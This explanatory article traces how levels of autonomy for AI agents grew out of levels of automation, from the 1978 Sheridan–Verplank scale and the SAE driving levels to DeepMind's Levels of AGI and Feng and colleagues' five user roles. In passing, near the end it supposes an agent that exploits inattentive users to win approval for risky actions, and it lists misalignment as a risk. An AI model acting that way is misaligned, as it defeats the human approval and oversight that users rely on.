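# Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents and Their Roots in Levels of Automation

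## The 1978 levels of automation and their simplified form

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment, usually through software tools, to carry out a request. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a company's billing software. The agent can read and edit the files, run commands and deploy the corrected program to the machines that customers use. It could propose a repair and wait for an answer, make the repair and ask only before deploying it, or do the whole job without asking or telling the programmer. Someone has to decide how much autonomy the agent gets, which here means the extent to which it operates without its user's involvement. Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well the agent can do the job, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every edit.

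A level of automation is a rank on an ordered scale for how much of a task the machine does or decides and how much the person does. Researchers have drawn up several such scales for AI agents since 2023, but the idea comes from engineers who worked on undersea robots in the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out ten levels in a 1978 technical report. According to *Human control of AI systems*, organisations still rely on those levels when they judge how advanced an artificial agent is.

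### The undersea problem

Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed what engineers knew about controlling underwater vehicles remotely, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates from somewhere else. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work, according to a report by the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was then developing an arm for a free-swimming submersible.

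In the 1970s, every way of working at depth had serious drawbacks. Divers were close to their limits, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible needs a pressure hull and life support, so it costs much more than the same vehicle without people inside. A teleoperator avoids the danger to divers and the cost of carrying a crew, but at the time its arm was slower and clumsier than a human hand, its cameras showed little in murky water, and signals arrived late and noisy. Control was even harder without a cable. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank considered a vehicle that sends back only slow-scan video or sonar, so the operator has to steer by an old picture. He proposed laying a "predictor" display over the picture. In simulation, it gave operators good control under conditions that otherwise made control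 practically impossible.

Sheridan and Verplank wrote that neither robots that could do everything by themselves nor the understanding needed to build them existed, in a passage that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues quote in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). Sheridan and Verplank instead proposed supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to a machine and then watches over it. *Human control of AI systems* divides the supervisor's work into five steps: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring, intervening when something goes wrong or the job is finished, and learning from the experience.

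SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks was building as thesis work in the same MIT laboratory, is a practical example. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024) lists it as the first supervisory interface for undersea teleoperation, though it credits the system to NASA. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator first moved it onto the nut by hand control and pressed a button to record the position. Further buttons told the computer to grip with a set force, turn the nut half a circle and pull outward slightly. If the arm then met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm moved back, let go and began another turn. If it met less, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Because the person chose the nut and the method while the computer determined after every half-turn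 whether to continue, neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the arrangement well.

Function allocation, as engineers already called it, is the general problem of deciding which parts of a job go to a person and which to a machine. The best-known aid was a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951, in work on air traffic control. Fitts credited people with noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning from particulars and exercising judgment, and machines with responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) calls the list well out of date, since sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of its items. Even with better hardware, a list of this kind assigns each function to either the person or the machine, which leaves no room for decisions they share.

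In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that he and Verplank wanted the 1978 levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. He added that they had never intended the levels as guidance for designers, although critics later faulted them for giving none.

### The ten levels in two wordings

Most people who know the scale know it from a shortened version, with one line per level, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases this ten-level list and the 1978 scale side by side. The 1978 column follows the *Automation* entry in Designing Buildings, an online encyclopedia for the construction industry. The entry cites no page of the original, but its sixth level matches the row that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, and its first level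 matches an independent scholarly description.

| Level | The 1978 scale | The ten-level list of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the task up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out options and makes a suggestion, which the person may ignore | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
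| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person decides whether to do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
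| 7 | The computer acts and tells the person what it did | The computer acts, and must then inform the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked | The computer informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts when told to, and decides whether the person should hear of it | The computer informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

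A coding agent that asks before it runs a command is at level 5 for that command. If it shows the command with a countdown and then runs it, it is at level 6. If it runs the command and records it in a log that the programmer can choose to open, it is at level 8.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, the computer takes on more of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission. From levels 7 to 9, the computer does the same work, but the person is entitled to less information about it. An agent that reports only when asked may not be more automated than one that always reports; it may just be less communicative. Cognitive engineers have made a broader case against single scales, based partly on doubts like this.

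The two wordings differ at both ends of the scale. At level 1 of the 2000 list, the computer does nothing. In the 1978 version it still carries out what the person has decided, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels in the same way. Johnson and colleagues read level 1 as work without automation, because the person finds the options, selects one and starts the action. But starting an action with a teleoperator means giving an order to a machine, since the operator on the ship doesn't touch the nut. The 1978 scale seems to have been about who decides, with the machine's help in execution more or less taken for granted. At level 10, the computer may inform the person in the older wording but ignores the person in the newer one.

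Sheridan did not treat the levels as fixed. His version in *Automation as alien* has nine, omitting the one at which the computer chooses whether to report. As Johnson and colleagues note, he had already remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

### What the shortened list left out

The original table ran to three pages. According to Johnson and colleagues, the first column described each level, the second listed the human's functions, and the third listed the computer's. Arrows between the second and third columns showed which function led to which. Sheridan and Verplank built the rows from six functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling. The ten-level list keeps only the descriptions, and the computer is the subject of nearly every line.

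Level 6 shows how much went missing. In the list, the computer allows the person a limited time to veto and then acts. The row that Johnson and colleagues print is an altered one, because they added a request for a report, and the report itself, from level 8 so as to have every function in one picture. Without those additions it has three pairs:

| The person | | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests options | → | Gets options |
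| Requests a selection | → | Selects an action |
| Approves the action | → | Starts the action |

In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer looks for options and selects one because a person asked it to. The simplified one-line version doesn't require a request, so it also covers a computer that comes up with an action itself, announces it and goes ahead unless stopped. This difference is large for a coding agent. The short description fits both an agent that repairs a test it was asked to repair, after a pause for objections, and one that announces, without being asked to do the work, that it is about to rewrite the billing system.

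The veto also changed. In the 1978 description, as Johnson and colleagues give it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 list, the human has a restricted time to veto. A ten-second countdown meets the 2000 wording, but might well fail the 1978 wording if a programmer needs a minute to read the proposed change.

The fuller table also has a fault here, which Johnson and colleagues point out. To stop an action in time, the person must be watching while the computer works and have some means of stopping it, but the row includes an approval and no stop. If the person does nothing, a computer that needs approval does not act, whereas one subject only to a veto goes ahead. A footnote to the original table allowed for other variations, so Sheridan and Verplank may not have regarded the rows as complete.

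The simplified form also drops the original title, in which Sheridan and Verplank offered levels for "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied the levels to whole activities of teams of people and machines. Repairing a test involves many such steps. The agent may open files at level 7, edit them at level 6 and put the result into service at level 5, and the 1978 scale has no rule for combining these into one number for the agent.

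### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had a larger purpose than reprinting a list. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, on the ground that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. To that end they split a task into four stages:

1. Information acquisition: sensing and gathering data.
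2. Information analysis: working out what the data mean, including what is likely to happen next.
3. Decision: choosing among possible actions.
4. Action: carrying out the choice.

Each stage has its own level of automation, so a description of a system takes four entries where the older scale gave one.

In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan describes pressure in air traffic control to let automation detect possible collisions and alert the controller, who then looks at the screen and resolves the problem. Such a tool is highly automated in acquisition and analysis, since it tracks the aircraft and predicts the conflict without being asked, but has little automation in decision and action, because the controller works out the remedy and talks to the pilots. An average of the four levels would describe the tool badly. It would also hide Sheridan's worry about whether a controller busy with something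 else has time to drop it, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft. This difficulty arises because only the early stages are automated.

SUPERMAN has nearly the opposite profile. The operator looked at the scene, understood it and decided what to do. The computer carried out the plan and did a little sensing and judging of its own about resistance on the thread. The collision alert and the robot arm have hardly anything in common, yet both might fall near the middle of a single scale.

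Anyone applying the model has to define the levels for each stage, because "high" has to mean something different at each one. A computer cannot veto or approve a radar reading, for example. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automated court decisions, had to write its own definitions for each stage. For acquisition, low automation meant that the computer gathers and displays material and offers to filter it. At the intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant, and at the high level it puts the material in order of priority. Full automation meant that it filters and prioritises without showing a person anything. For analysis, low automation meant that the computer makes predictions and a human interprets them. These definitions are sensible, but another researcher could draw the lines elsewhere, so two systems with the same label at the same stage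 may not be comparable across studies.

The 2000 paper titled its ten-level list "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", a title that MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* repeats. The list was therefore a scale for choosing what to do and did not claim to cover sensing or analysis. Later readers mostly kept the list without its title. Johnson and colleagues, *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) all credit their copies to the 2000 paper. Although that paper argued for four dimensions, it did much to spread a list with only one. Shneiderman, whose caption calls the scale "mind-limiting", objects that a single line can only represent cases in which more automation brings less human control. The four-stage model does not fully escape this objection, since each stage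 still has a line of that kind. Experiments have also examined whether people work better at some levels than at others.

### The driving levels

The other scale behind today's agent levels comes from the car industry. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first published its J3016 standard in 2014, defining six levels of driving automation. The levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

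| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warns, or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
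| 3, conditional automation | Drives | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4, high automation | Drives | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | Drives | System | System | Wherever a human driver could manage |

The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system may hold its lane and its distance for hours, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and is still driving. At level 3, the person may look away but must be ready to take the wheel on request. At level 4, the person does not need to be ready, because the system can bring the car to a safe state, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

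The last column has no counterpart in the 1978 scale. It covers the operational design domain, SAE's term for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. A driverless taxi that serves one city in fair weather is at level 4. Driving better would not move it to level 5, which requires the removal of those limits. The standard also assigns levels to a driving feature in use, not to the whole car. The same car can be at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 2 a few minutes later, when the traffic clears and the driver has to watch the road again.

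## Google DeepMind's autonomy levels for AGI

The driving levels gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary for an unfinished technology. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind tried to provide one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually called "Levels of AGI", appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It combines a grid that grades what a system can do with a scale of six autonomy levels for how people and the system work together. The link between the two is the paper's most debatable part.

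### The capability grid

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing accounts of AGI, including OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They left autonomy out of their own definition. In their view, a system qualifies as AGI by what it could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because deployment depends on law, ethics and social acceptance as well as ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the framework with explicitly treating autonomy as a separate dimension of how people and systems interact.

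The grid's rows show performance and its columns show generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Performance | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator, compiler | Services that pass small tasks to human workers |
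| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

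A general system is assigned a level when it meets that level's performance threshold on most cognitive tasks. The language models of September 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they ranked as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks, and the share of them that a system must pass, to a future benchmark. Without these details, people who accept the framework can still disagree about how to classify a system.

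### The six autonomy levels

The second scale runs from no AI to full autonomy. For each level, Morris and colleagues give examples, some of the risks it introduces, and the capability that "unlocks" it. For capability, they mostly distinguish what might be enough from what would likely be enough.

| Level | Who does what | Examples | Unlocking capability | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper; typing in a text editor | None | Existing risks only |
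| 1, Tool | The person fully controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Search engine; grammar checker; translating a sign | Possibly Emerging Narrow AI; likely Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2, Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents; generating code; a recommender system for most of one's entertainment | Possibly Competent Narrow AI; likely Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
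| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program; socialising with AI characters | Possibly Emerging AGI; likely Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4, Expert | The AI drives the interaction; the person guides it, gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possibly Virtuoso Narrow AI; likely Expert AGI | Widespread ennui; mass job losses; a decline of human exceptionalism |
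| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants, "not yet unlocked" | Likely Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend; concentration of power |

"Agent" has a narrower sense here than usual. A coding agent that asks before every command is an AI agent in the usual sense, but it is well below level 5. The level names describe the AI's role, whereas a later scheme uses "collaborator" and "consultant" for the user's role.

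Some of the examples do not fit their levels well. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure when a scientist submits a sequence, which seems closer to a consultant that acts only when asked, yet protein folding illustrates level 4, where the AI drives the interaction. A recommender system illustrates level 2, although it may choose what a person watches next without any request. Both placements seem to reflect how impressive or influential the AI is as much as who takes the initiative.

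### How different is this from Sheridan's scale?

Morris and colleagues argue that the older scales by Sheridan and his co-authors are framed from the computer's point of view and describe how much control a designer gives up to the computer, while their own levels describe styles of interaction between people and AI.

Levels 2 and 3 of the new scale support the complaint. Level 2 depends on who starts the work, and level 3 on whether the person and the AI settle the goals together. The ten-level list of 2000 covers neither. The complaint is less fair to the original 1978 table, which had a column for the human's functions and began its sixth row with a person's request. Level 2's condition, "only when invoked by a human", therefore partly restores something dropped from the shortened 2000 list.

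The contrast nearly disappears at the two ends of the scale, where "Human does everything" and "fully autonomous AI" could come from the 2000 list. The levels in between also follow a familiar order, with the person's part shrinking as the numbers rise. Morris and colleagues say their view is compatible with Shneiderman's view that a system can have high automation and high human control at once. But a single number from 0 to 5 cannot express that combination, so only their commentary, not the scale, is compatible with his view.

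The DeepMind definitions also leave out approval, veto and reporting, which the 1978 scale covers. The 1978 scale gives the coding agent that repairs a failing test in the billing software a different level depending on whether it asks before deploying the repair, deploys after a countdown, or deploys and leaves a log. Under the DeepMind definitions, all three versions could equally be consultants, because a programmer called on the agent, or experts, because the agent drives the work once it has started. The DeepMind scale therefore doesn't record whether the agent asks first, which is the difference that matters most to someone deciding whether it may touch the live system.

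### What "unlocking" means

Morris and colleagues describe how their two scales relate: "Increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." Designers and users then choose a way of working that balances several considerations, including safety.

The second half of the claim is well supported. Chess programs have long been better than any human player, yet people still use them as training partners, at level 3. Morris and colleagues also give reasons for using no AI at all, using self-driving cars as an example. Even if fully self-driving cars were common, people would need ordinary cars for driving lessons and tests, enthusiasts would want them for pleasure, and everybody might need one when extreme weather or a fault made the sensors unreliable. Similarly, a company may want a trainee programmer to repair the billing test unaided, even when an agent could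 finish sooner, because it will later need someone who can judge the agent's repairs. Loss of skills is the first risk in the table and appears as early as level 1. The paper also allows one system to have different levels in different circumstances, so the choice need not be permanent.

The first half is harder to interpret, because "unlock" could mean "make possible" or "make advisable". If it means "make possible", the claim is false, since a person can connect a weak model to a bank account and let it spend money unsupervised. The other meaning fits the paper better. Morris and colleagues write that levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system is also good at metacognition, which covers knowing the limits of its abilities and when to ask for help. On this reading, a level is unlocked when the system performs acceptably at it. But the paper gives no standard for "acceptably", and without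 one the table is more informed advice than a forecast that events could refute.

A second difficulty with the level 5 row is that it lists only general systems. Morris and colleagues classify a fully self-driving car as a Virtuoso or Superhuman narrow AI. Such a car can take its passengers anywhere without a driver, so full autonomy at a narrow task seems to require only narrow ability. If level 5 instead means autonomy over a wide range of tasks, then the autonomy scale partly measures generality, which Morris and colleagues meant to keep separate from autonomy.

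Morris and colleagues discuss at length why people might choose less autonomy than a system's capability permits, but they hardly consider that people might choose more. They also note that Emerging and Competent AGI may make mistakes in carrying out tasks, a risk that Expert AGI would probably reduce. A system deployed at level 5 too early would combine full autonomy with frequent mistakes. The table lists misalignment and concentrated power as risks of level 5, which are dangers of a very capable system, and leaves out the risk of deploying a less capable one at that level.

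### A fully autonomous system that asks for help

Morris and colleagues explain that a fully autonomous AI (Level 5) acts in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight, but "knows when to consult humans". This is puzzling if autonomy is the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement, because every consultation would then reduce the AI's autonomy.

The conflict eases if the level depends on who decides when to ask. At level 4 the person can be expected to guide the work, whereas at level 5 the system chooses whether to seek guidance. The 1978 scale is similar at its ninth level, where the computer decides whether to tell the person what it did. On this reading, counting questions can't distinguish level 4 from level 5, because a careful level 5 assistant might ask more often than a reckless level 4 one. An observer would have to find out whether the assistant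 chose to ask each question or was following a rule that someone else imposed.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which proposes its own measure of self-directed behaviour, criticises the DeepMind levels for describing people's deployment choices rather than a system's intrinsic capacity for self-direction. This is right for levels 0 to 2, and Morris and colleagues would probably accept it as a description of what they intended. It is only partly right for level 5, because no deployment choice can give a system the ability to recognise that it needs help.

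Researchers still cannot measure that ability well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework also co-written by Morris, Dafoe and Legg, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, including metacognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 grid used skilled adults. Metacognition is one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests. They also distinguish capabilities from propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks, and call for evaluating the two separately. The unlocking column is weak in this respect because it lists only abilities. An assistant may detect that it is unsure and carry on regardless, so reliable consultation also requires a disposition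 to consult.

The 2026 framework has no autonomy levels of its own. According to the framework, cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on its intended work.

### The forecast and the assistants of 2026

Personal assistants are the best test of the table because Morris and colleagues gave them as the example for level 5 and marked them "not yet unlocked". By July 2025 a product of roughly this kind was available. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent with its own computer that takes requests such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. It asked for the user's approval before some actions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims the new ChatGPT agent can run your errands*. When Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, they renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional" but left the entry for assistants unchanged.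 One can defend the entry by arguing that an agent that has to ask for approval is not fully autonomous.

A year later, such assistants were mass-market products. RTL's *ChatGPT Dots, Meta Muse, Claude Duet* (2026) describes technology companies competing to take over people's everyday tasks, and MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* adds OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark, which read email and shop for their users. Siegler (2026) points out in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's Muse, announced in September 2026, was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but also finds that most people have no idea what to do with such an assistant.

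Meta designed Muse to be more proactive than a chatbot and to work for longer stretches, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It can book, buy and negotiate. Each user's agent runs on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. A separate system, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Sentinel distinguishes reading from writing, grants permissions that expire, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. Users can adjust how proactive Muse is, and purchases and emails can require explicit approval, as TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports. When Muse pays a business that does not accept Link, Stripe's digital wallet, Link issues a single-use card number for the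 approved purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work gives users similar choices about what the agent may access, when it checks in and when it needs approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

By the paper's definitions, Muse is past level 2 because it doesn't always wait for a request. For routine errands it comes closest to level 4, where the AI leads and the person guides it. It falls short of level 5, which requires the AI itself to know when to consult people. In Muse, much of that decision depends on the user's settings and on Sentinel, a checkpoint Meta put outside the agent.

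When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accepts the claim, but its title suggests a level well below Virtuoso. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and co-author of the 2023 paper, rejected the claim. He still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with the *Financial Times*. The 2023 paper had matched Legg's earlier definition of AGI to the Competent level. If minimal AGI means about the same, Legg would place Virtuoso AGI, the unlocking capability, at least two levels above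 anything that existed in September 2026.

Test results show that AI systems are very strong in some areas and weaker in others. AGI Society lists Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions, among other feats of 2026, that AI systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. It also mentions that AI systems moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Benchmark scores are not percentiles of skilled adults, so they do not translate directly into levels on the grid. A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, so its best results alone cannot raise it.

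A score can also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. An unlocking capability is therefore a property of the whole system, and an engineer may change it without changing the model. In 2023 superintelligence, the top of the scale, meant outperforming every individual human, but Genewein and colleagues, including Dafoe and Legg, have since described it as more capable than large organisations of people.

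Companies sold autonomous assistants before anyone had shown Virtuoso AGI, though millions of downloads would not show whether the table was wrong. The sales are evidence against the idea that autonomy is held back until a system is capable enough. They don't contradict the more cautious claim that full autonomy works well only in very capable systems, because the assistants' makers did not grant full autonomy. But the makers did grant a good deal of autonomy earlier than the table suggests, since even level 4 was supposed to need Expert AGI for general work.

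They could do so partly because they limited the damage a mistake could do. Isolated machines, expiring permissions and single-use cards make it safer to leave an agent unsupervised without making it more capable. Morris and colleagues recognise that the interface, the task and the setting affect risk, but their table has no column for them, whereas the driving standard specifies the conditions in which a system may operate. A mediocre coding agent can have complete freedom in a disposable copy of the billing software, while a far better one may still have to ask before changing the version that charges customers.

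## Five levels named after the user's role

Google DeepMind's levels describe the AI's role, but not whether an agent asks before it acts. A scheme that names its levels after the user's role has to address that question. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington proposed a scheme with five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They wrote for developers who have to decide how much an agent does on its own. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, separately from what the agent is capable of and where it works.

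### Agents, users, agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues define an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Because the system is compound, developers can change how an agent behaves without changing the model, for instance by adding a button that pauses the agent.

An agent's user is whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI. In the paper's example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes a request to a second agent with specialist knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent may ask questions in return, but that does not make it a user, because it did not start the exchange.

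This definition lets the same five roles cover teams of agents, but it also weakens the connection between autonomy and human control. Suppose the coding agent that repairs the billing test tells a helper agent to find the fault and dictates every step. The helper has very little autonomy because its user, the coding agent, directs everything it does, but no person may have looked at any of its work. To find out how much human supervision there is, the company has to trace the requests back to a person.

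Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, two words that people often use interchangeably. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, because some people deny that software can have real intentions. Autonomy is the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They adapted this definition from robotics, where autonomy usually means the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. Their version treats autonomy as a matter of design instead of ability, which sets up their main argument.

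An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do very little. But it has high autonomy if it runs constantly in the background of an application, working through large numbers of sums without supervision. An agent that has many tools but regularly stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, treats "autonomous" and "agentic" as more or less the same property and places agents on one scale, along which people give up more and more control. The calculator agent has no obvious place on this scale, because it works unsupervised but can do very little.

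A company worried that its coding agent will deploy software unprompted can remove the deployment tool, which reduces the agent's agency, or require the agent to ask before using it, which reduces its autonomy. Both measures prevent unwanted deployments, but removing the tool also prevents the agent from making wanted ones.

### One report at five levels

Feng and colleagues explain their levels by giving the same agent the same job five times, changing only the user's role. The agent's model is about as good as the one behind OpenAI's computer-using agent, which can work with ordinary programs through their windows and buttons. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares a normal computer with its user. The job is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

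| Level and role | Who plans | Who acts | What the user controls | Examples in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request or after approval | The whole workflow | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| 2, Collaborator | User and agent | Both, on tasks they divide between them | Editing the plan and the agent's work; taking over at any time | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
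| 3, Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Mostly the agent | Messages, comments and requests for changes | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4, Approver | Agent | Agent | Approving or rejecting some actions; setting in advance which ones | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5, Observer | Agent | Agent | An emergency off-switch; activity logs to read | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

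**Operator.** The user breaks the job into parts and starts by searching for published studies. The agent follows along, suggests search terms, summarises a study when the user clicks a button and looks up concepts the user highlights. When the user downloads data and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete lines of code. It may propose an action unprompted, but it acts only after the user agrees. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone has to be accountable, and for people who want to learn a skill.

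They leave open where the user's long-term planning ends and the short-term planning that the agent may do begins. They also ask how an agent can recognise decisions that it should leave to the user because they depend on the user's preferences. Such decisions can be hard to spot. For example, to complete a line of code that adjusts wages for inflation, the agent has to pick a price index, and that choice could change what the report concludes.

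**Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly. The user delegates the reading and summarising to the agent and works on the hypotheses and data analysis in parallel. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who tells it to skip the article. Both put their findings into a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent wrote. If the agent gets stuck in an endless search or invents references, the user can take over its work.

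This arrangement suits jobs that the agent cannot do reliably from start to finish, or that people want to do partly themselves. However, an agent busy with its own tasks may not be available when the user wants it. Feng and colleagues do not settle how the user and agent should divide the work when the user doesn't yet know what the agent is good at, or what the agent should do when the user takes over halfway through a task.

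OpenAI's Operator belongs at this level, not at the operator level. The product is named after the agent, which operates a web browser, while the levels are named after the user's role.

**Consultant.** The agent takes charge of the plan and most of the work, and the user advises. The user may have no way to edit the plan or take control. If they think it is too early to look for data because the research questions aren't ready, they have to tell the agent, which then produces a new plan without that step. As it works, the agent asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with them. The user can comment on the draft, pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps.

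At this level the agent has to learn what the user knows and when a question is worth the interruption, whereas at the collaborator level the user has to learn what to delegate. The agent may therefore need a training period with each user. Feng and colleagues also ask what the agent should do when one requested change forces many others. If the user questions a source in the final draft, for example, the agent may have to reconsider the research questions it derived from that source.

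**Approver.** Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan only for information. It chooses the articles and datasets itself, and turns to the user when it needs a password or an access key, cannot continue, or is about to do something consequential. If the user has no key for an analysis tool, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm the format it has picked, a casual document with bullet points. A consultant-level agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

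Asking the user to confirm the format does not fit the definition very well. Feng and colleagues write that approver-level agents contact users only about problems the agents cannot resolve alone or actions that need a sign-off, and using bullet points seems to be neither. The example still shows how much the user's contribution has shrunk, from an open answer to a yes or no.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" leaves more serious problems open at the approver level than at any other. Users may approve requests without thinking, and there is now evidence from coding agents on how people handle approvals. An agent with goals of its own could exploit an inattentive user to get permission for risky actions. The agent also has to know which actions are consequential, because it will not ask about one it overlooks.

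**Observer.** The agent takes the original request and returns a finished report with code, analysis and figures. It changes the plan as it reads, downloads data from government agencies, and rewrites the text several times. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or works around the problem. The user can read its activity logs and shut it down, but cannot give it any input.

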